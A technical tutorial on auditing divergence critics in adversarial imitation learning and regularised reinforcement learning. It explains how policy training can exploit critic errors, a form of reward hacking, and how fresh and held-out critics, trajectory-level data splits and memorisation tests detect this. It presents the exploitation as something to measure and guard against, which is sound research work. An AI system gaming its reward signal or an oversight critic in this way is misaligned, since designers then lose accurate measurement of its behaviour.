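# How to tell whether a policy has fooled its divergence critic: fresh critics, held-out critics and known-divergence tests

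## What a divergence critic measures and how a policy can fool it

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive when they differ. A divergence critic is a neural network that estimates a divergence from samples when nobody can write down the probabilities. Researchers use critics to train image generators. In reinforcement learning, they use them to make an agent imitate an expert or to keep it close to behaviour that its designers already trust. The critic's output serves as a reward or a penalty, so training pushes the agent towards whatever improves that output. Sometimes the estimate improves because the agent's behaviour has moved closer to the expert's, but sometimes it improves when the behaviour has not. In the second case the agent has "fooled" the critic, which means that training has exploited an error in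 the network, not that the agent intended to deceive it.

An agent acts according to a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running the policy in an environment produces a distribution over state-action pairs, the occupancy measure: the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

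μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ],

where γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a result on which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build their method. An agent that matches an expert's occupancy measure has therefore matched the expert's way of acting, at least in the states that the two visit.

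### Five divergences

Let P and Q be two distributions that assign probabilities p(x) and q(x) to an outcome x. The density ratio is p(x)/q(x). Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

- Kullback–Leibler (KL): KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]. It responds most to outcomes that P produces often and Q rarely, and it is infinite if P ever produces something that Q cannot. Swapping P and Q changes its value.
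- Jensen–Shannon (JS): JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M is the equal mixture (P + Q)/2. It responds to how well an ideal classifier could tell which distribution a single sample came from, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693.
- Chi-squared: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ q(x)[p(x)/q(x) − 1]². Because the formula squares the density ratio, a handful of outcomes that P makes far likelier than Q does can dominate the total.
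- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. This equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to any event. It responds to how much probability has moved and ignores where it went.
- Wasserstein-1: W₁(P, Q) = min E‖x − y‖, where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing samples x from P with samples y from Q. It responds to distance, since it is the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn P into Q.

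Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example that sets four of these apart. P is uniform on a vertical line segment, and Q is uniform on a parallel segment a distance θ away. For every θ other than zero, KL is infinite, JS is ln 2 and total variation is 1, however near the segments lie. Only W₁, which equals θ, registers that Q is getting closer. (Definitions of JS vary. The formulas in *Wasserstein GAN* and in Ho and Ermon's paper omit the two halves, which doubles the value.)

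### From a classifier's score to a lower bound

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the training scheme behind most of what follows. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, with distribution Q. A second network D receives both real samples from P and generated ones, and outputs the probability that each is real. A classifier used as a critic is called a discriminator. Training alternates between updates to D that raise E_P[ln D] + E_Q[ln(1 − D)] and updates to the generator that lower it.

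Ho and Ermon applied the scheme to policies. P becomes the expert's occupancy measure and Q the policy's. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy to collect trajectories, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then updates the policy by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the signal for each state-action pair. The formulas here follow Goodfellow's convention, in which D is high for the expert's samples, whereas Ho and Ermon's D is high for the policy's. The method is still in use. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same two alternating steps, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines a discriminator reward with a second, action-based term.

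The link between classification and divergence takes a few lines. At a single outcome x, the discriminator's objective contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D). The derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) vanishes at

D*(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

which is therefore the best output. Write m = (p + q)/2 for the mixture's probability and substitute D* into half the objective:

½E_P[ln D*] + ½E_Q[ln(1 − D*)] = ½ Σ p ln(p/2m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/2m) = JS(P, Q) − ln 2.

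Any other D makes the left-hand side smaller or leaves it equal. So for every discriminator, good or bad,

JS(P, Q) ≥ ln 2 + ½E_P[ln D] + ½E_Q[ln(1 − D)].

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. In expectation, it never exceeds the true divergence, whatever the critic, and it equals the divergence for the best critic. We can estimate both expectations by averaging over samples, without knowing p or q. The best discriminator D* also gives the density ratio, since D*/(1 − D*) = p/q.

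KL has a counterpart, the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For a critic T that outputs any real number,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

The proof uses Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm outside an average: E_P[T] − KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(e^T q/p)] ≤ ln E_Q[e^T]. Equality holds when T is the log density ratio plus any constant. *MINE* (2018) uses a neural network for T to estimate mutual information, which is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026) proves that a second common bound for KL, E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)], is never tighter than the first for the same T. *f-GAN* (2016) trains generators with bounds of this second type for a family of divergences that includes KL, JS and chi-squared.

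Wasserstein-1 (W₁) is the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over functions f whose output changes no faster than their input, so any such f gives a lower bound. Arjovsky and colleagues limit the steepness of f by clipping the network's weights, but the resulting limit K is unknown, so even a perfect critic of this kind gives W₁ multiplied by an unknown constant.

### Slack

Slack is the true divergence minus the value that a given critic's lower bound reports. It is never negative, and it is zero only for a best critic. Since the reported value equals the true divergence minus the slack, subtracting the value after some training from the value before gives

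reported fall = true fall + growth in slack.

An update to the critic can only aim to reduce slack, because the two distributions stay fixed during it. An update to the policy optimises the critic's estimate as a whole, and nothing in the objective favours changing the true divergence over changing the slack. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) made this point about generators, noting that minimising a lower bound can shrink the divergence or just loosen the bound. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) adds that loosening the bound does not guarantee a better generator, and that the usual remedy is to keep training the discriminator alongside the generator. Critic exploitation is a change in the critic's estimate that results from optimising the policy and is not matched by a change in the true divergence. It typically takes the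 form of growing slack.

A policy can fool its critic even when there are only three possible outcomes. Suppose the expert produces the first two equally often and never produces the third. The policy starts out favouring the first.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy at the start, Q₀ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Critic's output D | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.9 |
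| Policy after the move, Q₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Best output against Q₁ | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |

The critic is optimal on the first two outcomes: 0.5/1.4 is 0.357 and 0.5/0.6 is 0.833. Its 0.9 on the third is an accident of how the network generalises. Neither distribution produced that outcome during the critic's training, so the data put no constraint on the output there. (Goodfellow and colleagues observe in their proof that the discriminator need not even have a definition outside the outcomes that the two distributions produce.)

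At the start, the expert's samples contribute ½E_P[ln D] = −0.303 and the policy's contribute −0.288. Adding ln 2 gives an estimate of 0.102 nats, which equals the true JS. The policy then moves to Q₁ while the critic stays fixed. The expert's term does not change, but the policy's term drops to −1.033, so the estimate falls to −0.643 while the true JS rises to 0.423. In the identity above, the estimate falls by 0.744, the true JS falls by −0.321, and the slack grows from zero to 1.065.

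Outcome 3 accounts for 0.921 of the slack and outcome 1 for the remaining 0.144. Outcome 1 contributes because its score of 0.357 suited a policy that overproduced it, and the policy no longer does. Outcome 2 contributes nothing because the policy produces it as often as before.

With D fixed, the estimate is linear in the policy's probabilities and tangent to the true JS at Q₀, so a small shift of probability between outcomes 1 and 2 changes both at the same rate. Small steps offer no protection with outcome 3, because moving 0.01 of probability there from outcome 1 lowers the estimate by about 0.009 and raises the true JS by about 0.002. The estimate is lowest, at −0.761, when the policy always produces outcome 3, but the true JS is then at its maximum, ln 2. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the general pattern: the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its probability on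 the points that the discriminator scores highest.

Sampling error aside, a negative estimate shows that the critic is wrong, because no divergence is below zero. An estimate of −0.643 means a slack of at least 0.643, and we can tell this without knowing P or Q. Negative estimates do occur in practice. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) reports that the discriminator's objective cycles, turning positive or large after the discriminator trains and negative or very small after the generator trains. A positive estimate doesn't show that the critic is right. If the critic in the example had output 0.5 on the third outcome, the same move would have taken the estimate from 0.102 to 0.001, which looks like nearly perfect imitation, even though the true JS would still be 0.423.

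### Lag, memorisation and the wrong objective

Three other problems leave similar traces, and each calls for a different repair.

A critic may simply lag behind the policy. Suppose the policy in the example had gone from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9, 0). By symmetry the true JS is again 0.102, but the old critic's estimate drops to −0.438 because its scores are out of date. A few updates on current samples bring the estimate back up. Every adversarial run has some of this lag. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that a single generator step is enough to make the discriminator suboptimal, while Goodfellow and colleagues count on the discriminator staying near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. An estimate logged just after a policy update can therefore suggest exploitation even in a healthy run. The discrepancy counts as exploitation when it persists through the critic's next updates,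 either because the critic stays wrong about the policy's current samples or because the policy finds new errors as fast as the updates repair old ones. The line between lag and exploitation is not sharp. A frozen critic keeps lagging because it receives no updates while the policy trains against it.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data's if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* states the same condition for policies. Slack is always zero under that condition, so these convergence results don't rule out a policy fooling a critic that falls short of its optimum.

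A critic that has memorised its training data errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the divergence. The lower bound holds for averages over the distributions or over new samples from them, but it can fail badly on the samples that trained the critic. If P and Q are the same continuous distribution, the true JS is zero, yet a large enough network can still memorise which training samples carried which label, and its estimate on those samples then approaches ln 2. Goodfellow and colleagues gave overfitting on finite datasets as one reason not to train the discriminator to completion in each round. The policy has done nothing to cause this error, which can be detected by evaluating the critic on samples it never trained on.

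The third look-alike involves no estimation error, so a better critic would not help. The true divergence moves as reported, but the behaviour is still bad because the designers chose the wrong divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise one common choice, a penalty on the difference between two policies' action probabilities in each state. If an agent departs from a trusted policy with probability 0.01 at each step, and one departure leads to a place it cannot leave, the two policies look almost identical in each state. Yet over a hundred steps the agent has a 63% chance of ending up there, and only the occupancy measure reflects that. The choice among the five divergences matters as well. Poole and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising KL or JS gave a wide curve over both peaks, while minimising KL with its arguments swapped gave a narrow curve over the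 higher one. An imitator that copies only one of an expert's two habits may therefore be minimising its divergence correctly.

### Lowering, limiting and raising a divergence

What exploitation looks like depends on which way the policy pushes the estimate.

In imitation learning, the policy lowers the critic's estimate of the divergence between its behaviour and the expert's. When the policy fools the critic, the estimate falls further than the true divergence, perhaps below zero. The agent's behaviour stops approaching the expert's or, as in the three-outcome example, moves away from it.

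In the second use, the divergence is penalised to keep it small. Laidlaw and colleagues study agents that optimise a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. They prove that subtracting a chi-squared penalty, computed between the agent's occupancy measure and that of a trusted base policy, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In their experiments, a discriminator network approximates the divergence. The guarantee applies to the true divergence, but the agent is penalised according to the estimate. If the estimate is a lower bound with slack S, and the penalty is λ units of reward per nat, the agent's penalty is too small by λS. A low, flat estimate alongside a rising proxy reward can then mean either that the agent is exploiting the critic or that the penalty is working. If the estimate goes negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from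 the base policy.

Other agents are rewarded for raising a divergence, such as the mutual information between a skill they are told to perform and the states they visit. A lower bound helps the designers here because, apart from sampling error, it cannot exceed the true divergence. The policy can still raise the estimate falsely in two ways. First, it can drift towards behaviour that the critic happens to tell apart more easily, which shrinks the slack and raises the estimate while the true divergence stays the same. The estimate can rise this way by no more than the initial slack. Second, the policy can exploit an estimate that is not a lower bound. A common shortcut takes the density ratio from the critic and inserts it directly into the formula for the divergence. Poole and colleagues point out that with a suboptimal discriminator the result is a biased approximation that is not guaranteed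 to be either an upper or a lower bound. A policy can raise such an estimate without any fixed limit, and a critic that has memorised its samples also inflates it.

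## Choosing the quantity to audit and setting samples aside

An audit checks the training critic's estimate against a better estimate of the same divergence. Two estimates can disagree because they measure different things, so the auditor first writes down what the samples are, how much weight each step gets and which divergence the claim is about. The auditor must also set aside some of the expert's data before the run starts, because data already used in the run can't be held out later.

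### Actions, states, pairs or trajectories

Suppose an agent faces the same state twice per episode and goes left or right each time. Policy A tosses a coin at each step. Policy B tosses a coin once and repeats the result at the second step. Policy C always goes left. The total variation between them depends on what we compare:

| Samples | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | 0 |
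| State-action pairs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A critic that receives only states cannot tell these policies apart, however long it trains, while one that receives state-action pairs can tell C from A but not B from A. The result that each occupancy measure belongs to one policy covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, so it does not apply to B, which needs memory. Human demonstrators and recurrent networks have memory and can behave like B.

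In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove that, for a family of divergences that includes KL, JS and total variation, the divergence between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions. Comparing trajectories is therefore the most demanding test. But the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so an accurate estimate needs far more samples, which is why they use state-action pairs instead.

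Comparing action probabilities state by state takes the least work, since it needs no critic if both policies' probabilities are available. For trajectories of T steps, Ke and colleagues give

KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π_E) = T × E_s[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s))],

where π_E is the expert and the average runs over the states that π visits. The environment's own transition probabilities cancel. An average of 0.01 nats per step therefore comes to 1 nat over 100 steps.

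Laidlaw and colleagues object to action-level penalties because small departures from the base policy add up. They observed this in a simulator of diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that counts the cost of insulin. One policy's actions stayed close to the base policy's, tending to give slightly less insulin, but the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty strength, a chi-squared penalty on actions left the median true reward at −74,800, no better than the base policy's −72,600, while a penalty on state-action pairs raised it to −47,600. The action and state-action divergences are the same when an episode has only one step, as when a chatbot answers a single prompt and the whole answer counts as one action.

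Discounting can hide a difference too. If two policies act identically for 500 steps and then never visit the same state again for another 500, the total variation between their state distributions is 0.5 when every step is weighted equally, but about 0.007 when γ = 0.99. A critic trained on all steps equally, as in the algorithm of Ke and colleagues, estimates the undiscounted quantity. To estimate the discounted one, the auditor samples step t with probability proportional to γ^t. A fair check of the training critic uses the same weighting as the training run, and a separate undiscounted estimate is also useful if late behaviour matters.

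Even an exact divergence, measured at a sensible level, may fail to separate good behaviour from bad. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small gridworlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. It checks whether any weight on the occupancy divergence from the safe policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases, none did. An audit of the critic can't detect this problem, because the critic's divergence estimate may be accurate.

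### Which divergence the claim concerns

Whether a policy has stayed close to the base policy can depend on which divergence is measured. Suppose the base policy does something with probability 0.0001 and the trained policy does it with probability 0.01. If we group all other behaviour into one outcome, the total variation is 0.0099 and the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base is 0.036 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. Laidlaw and colleagues favour chi-squared because its penalty grows exponentially with the log density ratio, while KL's grows only linearly.

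The order of the arguments also matters, as it did when Poole and colleagues fitted one bell curve to two peaks. Ke and colleagues give a driving example in which the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Minimising KL(expert‖learner) can steer the learner into the obstacle, while minimising KL(learner‖expert) makes it pick a side. A fall in one divergence is therefore not evidence that the other has fallen.

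The auditor should begin with the divergence that the run reported, since a fresh critic that estimates a different divergence could give a different value even if both critics are accurate. The critic's loss doesn't always show which divergence was reported. Laidlaw and colleagues train their discriminator with a classification loss, which gives a lower bound on JS, and then convert its output into an estimate of chi-squared. A good classification loss on new samples therefore supports a claim about JS but doesn't certify the chi-squared estimate.

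### Splitting the data by trajectory

The auditor splits the expert's data and the policy's data each into three parts, for training the critic, early stopping and testing. As the critic trains, its estimate on the early-stopping part typically rises, then falls as the critic starts to memorise the training part. The auditor keeps the version from the peak. This choice favours versions that happened to do well on the early-stopping part, so the auditor reports the estimate from the test part, which influenced neither the critic's weights nor the choice of version.

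Each trajectory goes entirely into one part. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) states the usual assumption that the expert produces each trajectory independently. Steps within a trajectory are not independent, because a robot's joint angles at step 41 nearly determine those at step 42, so a critic that has memorised one will recognise the other. Ho and Ermon split state-action pairs 70/30 into training and validation parts to decide when to stop training a simple baseline. If such a split assigns pairs at random, about 91% of the validation pairs have at least one neighbouring step in the training part, which would hide memorisation in an audit. Ten trajectories of a thousand steps each therefore count as ten independent draws, not ten thousand, when judging how much data a verdict needs.

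Policy data is easy to get in a simulator, where the auditor can run the final policy again with new random seeds. Choosing expert data is harder because training has fitted the policy to the demonstrations that the training critic saw, so the policy may match those trajectories better than it matches the expert in general. Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, handled the same problem with images. They split the training images into halves, trained the generator on one half only, and kept 10,000 further images as a test set. They then trained new critics on each half to test whether the generator was closer to the images it had learned from, and found no consistent gap.

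With only eight demonstrations, a three-way split leaves two or three trajectories in each part. Cross-fitting uses them better. In its leave-one-trajectory-out form, the auditor trains eight critics. Each one trains on six demonstrations, stops early on a seventh and scores the eighth, and every demonstration takes one turn as the eighth. Writing D₋ₖ for the critic that never saw demonstration k, the JS estimate is

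ln 2 + (1/8) Σₖ { ½ mean[ln D₋ₖ over demonstration k] + ½ mean[ln(1 − D₋ₖ) over the policy's test data] }.

Each term in the sum, with ln 2 added, is a lower bound in expectation, so their average is too. The critics share most of their training data, so the eight scores are not independent, and the spread of the scores can understate the uncertainty. Cross-fitting suits the Donsker–Varadhan bound less well when the expert's samples enter through the logarithm of an average. With few samples, that logarithm is too low on average, which inflates the estimate.

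This protects against memorisation by the new critics, but if all eight demonstrations entered the original run, the policy still depends on every one of them. The best remedy is to record new demonstrations from the same expert. If that isn't possible, the auditor can repeat the whole run eight times, withholding a different demonstration each time, although the result then describes the training method and not one particular policy.

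### What a run must save

- Policy checkpoints from the start, the end and several points between. Without an early one, nobody can measure how far the true divergence moved.
- Snapshots of the training critic from the same moments, with a note of which class it labels 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that most modern code labels the expert 1, the opposite of Ho and Ermon's convention. A mix-up reverses the meaning of every score.
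- Random seeds, and a record of which demonstrations the training critic saw.
- The demonstrations that it never saw, stored where the training code cannot load them.
- The code and any running statistics that the networks use to normalise their inputs or internal signals.

The last item can affect results. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) found in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that changing the batch size at test time drastically changed their generator's performance when normalisation relied on the statistics of each batch. Their experiments also show why policy and critic checkpoints should be saved in pairs. Training their image generator, BigGAN, tended to end in a sudden collapse of image quality, so they went back to checkpoints from before the collapse and froze one network at a time. The discriminator stayed stable when they froze the generator,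 but freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse immediately and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, against a normal range of 0 to 3.

### Recognising a critic that has memorised

The basic test compares the critic's outputs on the expert data it trained on with its outputs on held-out expert data. When Brock and colleagues ran this test on BigGAN's discriminator, its accuracy was above 98% on the training images but 50% to 55% on the validation images, which is about the same as guessing. No form of regularisation changed this. In their view, the discriminator is meant to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator and need not generalise, so they did not regard the result as a failure.

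An auditor has to read the same figures differently. The share of real images that a classifier calls real, minus the share of generated images it calls real, is a lower bound on total variation. Suppose the discriminator also called 2% of generated images real. The estimated bound would then be 0.96 on the training images but only 0.48 to 0.53 on the validation images, so about half of the apparent distance would come from memorisation.

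Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, turned the comparison into a running measure:

r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated]).

Here D is the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, and high values mean "real". r_v is 0 if the discriminator gives validation images, which are real images it wasn't trained on, the same average output as its real training images, and 1 if it gives them the same average output as generated images. With mean outputs of 2 on training images, −1 on validation images and −2 on generated images, r_v is 0.75. For a policy, the three groups are the demonstrations used to train the critic, the withheld demonstrations and the policy's own behaviour.

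Karras and colleagues preferred a second measure, r_t = E[sign(D_train)], for adjusting how heavily they distorted the images during training. It needs no validation set. Their target of 0.6 corresponds to positive outputs on 80% of the training images. This measure is a poor guide for an audit, because a critic that correctly separates an expert from a bad imitator also gives positive outputs on nearly all the expert's data. The validation measure avoids that confusion but becomes unstable when the critic barely separates the two sources, since its denominator is then close to zero. It also detects memorisation only of the expert's data. A critic trained repeatedly on stored policy trajectories can memorise those too, so the auditor should compare its outputs on old and new policy data in the same way.

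Imitation critics have shown the same weakness. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, learned rewards from eight expert trajectories and then tested the discriminator on unseen behaviour from the same expert. They took an error rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting, and found that training the discriminator on larger sets of samples lowered the error rate. *DiffAIL* (2023) describes a similar test in which the critic trained on 4 trajectories and then scored 36 others, or 36,000 state-action pairs, with a pair passing if the output was at least 0.5. A critic that outputs 0.9 for everything would pass every pair, so such a test also needs to include the policy's behaviour.

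### Evaluations that reward memorisation

A policy or generator can also memorise, and some evaluations give it a better score for doing so. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compared a trained image generator with a "model" that replays its training images. The first measure was Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular score that compares summary statistics of image features, where lower is better. Against the test set, the replayed images scored 5.63 and the generator 38.6. Gulrajani and colleagues then trained a new critic to separate each source from the test images. On that measure the generator scored better, with 12.9 against 14.7 for the replayed images.

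Gulrajani and colleagues attribute this to the size of the sample from the model. If m samples are enough to estimate a divergence accurately, that divergence can hardly distinguish a good model from a list of m² memorised examples, because m draws from the list will usually contain no repeats. They therefore gave the critic 25 million generated images. In a further experiment, replaying 1,024 training images was enough to beat a well-trained generator on Fréchet Inception Distance, but beating it under the new critic took more than a million. When the critic had a quarter as many channels in each layer, 32,768 images were enough, so the critic needs capacity as well as data.

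The available data usually limits the size of the test set, and a small test set biases the estimate because a critic large enough to detect a memorising generator can also memorise the test images. To keep that bias from distorting comparisons, they kept the test set at 10,000 images and cut the sample of training images to the same size. They also scored 64 generators against both a 10,000-image test set and one of 1.29 million, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly, which supports using a small test set to rank models. An audit also has to measure how large a change was, which requires the separate test part described above.

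Gulrajani and colleagues object to an earlier procedure by Danihelka and colleagues, which trained one independent critic and used it to estimate the distance to the training, validation and test sets. The critic had trained on only one of those sets, so the three estimates came from different procedures and had different biases. A gap between them could reflect the critic's memorisation, the generator's or both. Gulrajani and colleagues instead trained a new critic from scratch for each set. (The measure r_v does use one critic on two sets, but there the critic's own memorisation is what we want to detect.)

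The same design works for an imitator. The auditor trains one critic to separate the policy from demonstrations used in the run, and another to separate the policy from an equal number of withheld demonstrations. Both critics have the same architecture, training time and splits. If the policy is clearly closer to the demonstrations used in the run, it has fitted those trajectories more closely than the expert's behaviour in general.

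## Training fresh critics on the final policy's samples

A fresh critic is a network that the auditor trains from scratch, after the run ends, to distinguish the final policy's behaviour from the expert's. The policy never trained against it, so no policy update can have exploited its errors. If the fresh critic's lower bound is higher than the training critic's on the same samples, the training critic's estimate is too low.

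### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy. Load the final checkpoint with its normalisation statistics, and keep whatever action noise the run used, since the noise is part of the distribution that the training critic saw.
2. Run the policy with new random seeds. Divide its trajectories and the withheld expert trajectories into parts for training, early stopping and testing.
3. Train several critics, say five, from different random initialisations. Stop each one when its loss on the early-stopping part no longer improves, and keep its best version.
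4. Put the fresh critics and the training critic into the same lower bound, and evaluate them all on the same test samples.
5. Repeat the whole exercise at earlier checkpoints of the policy and the training critic, with the same amount of data and the same stopping rule.

The auditor reports the test score of the fresh critic that did best on the early-stopping part. Choosing the critic with the highest test score would bias the result upwards. For the JS bound, the auditor can instead average the critics' output probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged critic's bound is at least as high as the average of the separate bounds.

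### Why the gap is a lower bound on slack

Write Δ for the true divergence and L(C) for the expected value of the lower bound with critic C. Let F be a fresh critic and T the training critic. Since the bound holds for any critic, L(F) ≤ Δ. Subtracting L(T) from both sides gives

L(F) − L(T) ≤ Δ − L(T) = slack of T.

The proof holds however good or bad F is. A poor fresh critic makes the gap smaller, which can hide slack but can't create any. If the gap is negative, the inequality is still true but useless, and the auditor should train the fresh critics better before drawing any conclusion.

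In the three-outcome example, after the policy had moved to Q₁, the training critic's estimate was −0.643 and the true JS was 0.423. Suppose an imperfect fresh critic outputs 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three outcomes. Its estimate is 0.378, which is 1.021 above the training critic's. This gap is just under the true slack of 1.065, and the auditor can compute the gap without knowing P or Q.

With real data the two expectations become averages over test trajectories. For JS, the ln 2 cancels and the gap is

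½ mean_P[ln D_F − ln D_T] + ½ mean_Q[ln(1 − D_F) − ln(1 − D_T)].

Both critics score the same samples, so some of the noise cancels too. If trajectories are equally long, the auditor averages the differences within each trajectory, computes a standard error for each of the two terms from the spread between trajectories, and adds the squares of the two errors. The inequality does not cover estimates that aren't lower bounds, such as one made by putting a density ratio into the chi-squared formula.

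A large gap proves that the training critic has slack, but it may also have a lot of slack when the gap is small, because the fresh critics may fail to detect the same differences.

### Comparing the gap with its value early in the run

A training critic has slack in healthy runs as well. Besides the usual lag, dropout or some other regularisation may restrict it, and it gets only a few updates per round, whereas a fresh critic trains on a fixed policy until it stops improving. Suppose an audit gave these JS estimates, in nats:

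| Share of run completed | Training critic | Fresh critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The final gap shows that the training critic's estimate is at least 0.31 too low. The gap was already 0.10 when the policy had barely trained, so only the growth of 0.21 could be due to exploitation. The training critic's estimate fell by 0.40 over the run and the fresh critics' estimate by 0.19, so about half of the reported progress is missing from the better estimate. If the gap had been 0.31 at every checkpoint, both estimates would have fallen by the same amount. Most of the gap's growth came in the second half of the run, when the training critic's estimate fell by 0.20 and the fresh estimate by 0.02.

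Growth in slack is harder to prove than slack itself. The training critic's slack equals the gap plus the fresh critic's own slack, so

growth in slack = growth in gap + growth in the fresh critic's slack.

The last term can be negative. If the early fresh critics were poor and the late ones good, the gap would widen even though the training critic had not become worse, so the recipe must stay the same at every checkpoint. It also helps to give the fresh critics more data or training time at an early and a late checkpoint. If the early estimate rises much more than the late one, part of the apparent growth in the gap came from the audit.

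Two further checks help identify why a gap is growing. To test for lag, the auditor gives a copy of the training critic its usual few updates on current samples, then checks whether the gap closes and stays closed when the policy resumes training. To test for overconfidence, the auditor uses the early-stopping part to fit a multiplier and an offset for the critic's raw output, keeping the rest of the network fixed. A critic that has memorised its demonstrations may output 0.000001 on an unfamiliar expert pair. The logarithm of that is −13.8, so a few such pairs can produce a wide gap. If rescaling closes the gap, the critic ranked the samples soundly and only its confidence was wrong.

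### Choosing the fresh critic's architecture and objective

A fresh critic with the training critic's architecture controls for capacity. If it does better, a network of that design could have given a better estimate, and the fault lies in how the run trained the original critic. A larger critic can tighten the bound further, but it memorises more easily, and the extra gap may reflect the original network's limited size rather than exploitation. Training both kinds of critic separates the effect of size from that of exploitation. Regularisation affects how tight a JS or KL bound is but not whether it holds, so the auditor can choose the regularisation strength on the early-stopping part.

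The most direct evidence on how much these choices matter comes from image generators trained against a discriminator, known as generative adversarial networks (GANs). Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training*, compared GANs trained on three objectives: Goodfellow's original, a least-squares version related to chi-squared, and the Wasserstein version. For each generator, they trained a new, randomly initialised critic to separate training images from generated ones, then scored the critic on test images and newly generated ones. They split the MNIST set of handwritten digits into 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and the CIFAR10 set of small photographs into 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

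The winner was mostly the same under each divergence. The least-squares and Wasserstein critics both ranked the least-squares GAN first on MNIST and CIFAR10, and the Wasserstein GAN first on a set of bedroom photographs. So a generator did not gain an advantage from being scored with the objective it had trained on. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that uses a fixed similarity function instead of a trained critic, was the exception and ranked the Wasserstein GAN first on MNIST and CIFAR10. Rankings below first place varied more. On CIFAR10, the Wasserstein critics ranked the original GAN second, while the least-squares critics ranked it last by a small margin. The differences between the three GANs were statistically significant under the least-squares measure but not under the Wasserstein one.

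Im and colleagues also varied the critic's width across four sizes, from 64, 128 and 256 feature maps in successive layers up to 320, 640 and 1,280, and got similar results. The amount of training data mattered more. When they trained one set of critics on 300 validation images and another on 90,000, the two sets agreed 88% of the time for least-squares critics but only 55% of the time, slightly better than chance, for Wasserstein critics. An auditor with few demonstrations should therefore be wary of a Wasserstein estimate.

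In another experiment, they scored six generators on the same MNIST test images with two sets of critics, one trained on images from the generators' training data and the other on validation images. Under the least-squares measure, the order of the best three generators reversed between the two sets. The training-data critics gave those three nearly equal scores (−0.312, −0.318 and −0.323), so noise may explain some of the reversal. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the two sets of critics gave nearly the same scores. These results are mostly about rankings, but an audit needs the size of a change in one policy, and critics that agree on which generator is best can still all underestimate its distance from the data.

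### Starting from scratch or from the training critic

Im and colleagues found that training a critic from random initialisation was unstable with the original GAN objective, and they reported the measure based on that objective only for MNIST. They note that a discriminator in ordinary GAN training continues from its previous version instead of starting again. An auditor who hits the same problem can train with the least-squares loss, which at an outcome x is p(D − 1)² + qD². Setting its derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q), the same optimum as before. The auditor can then clip the outputs to lie strictly between 0 and 1 and use the clipped critic in the JS bound.

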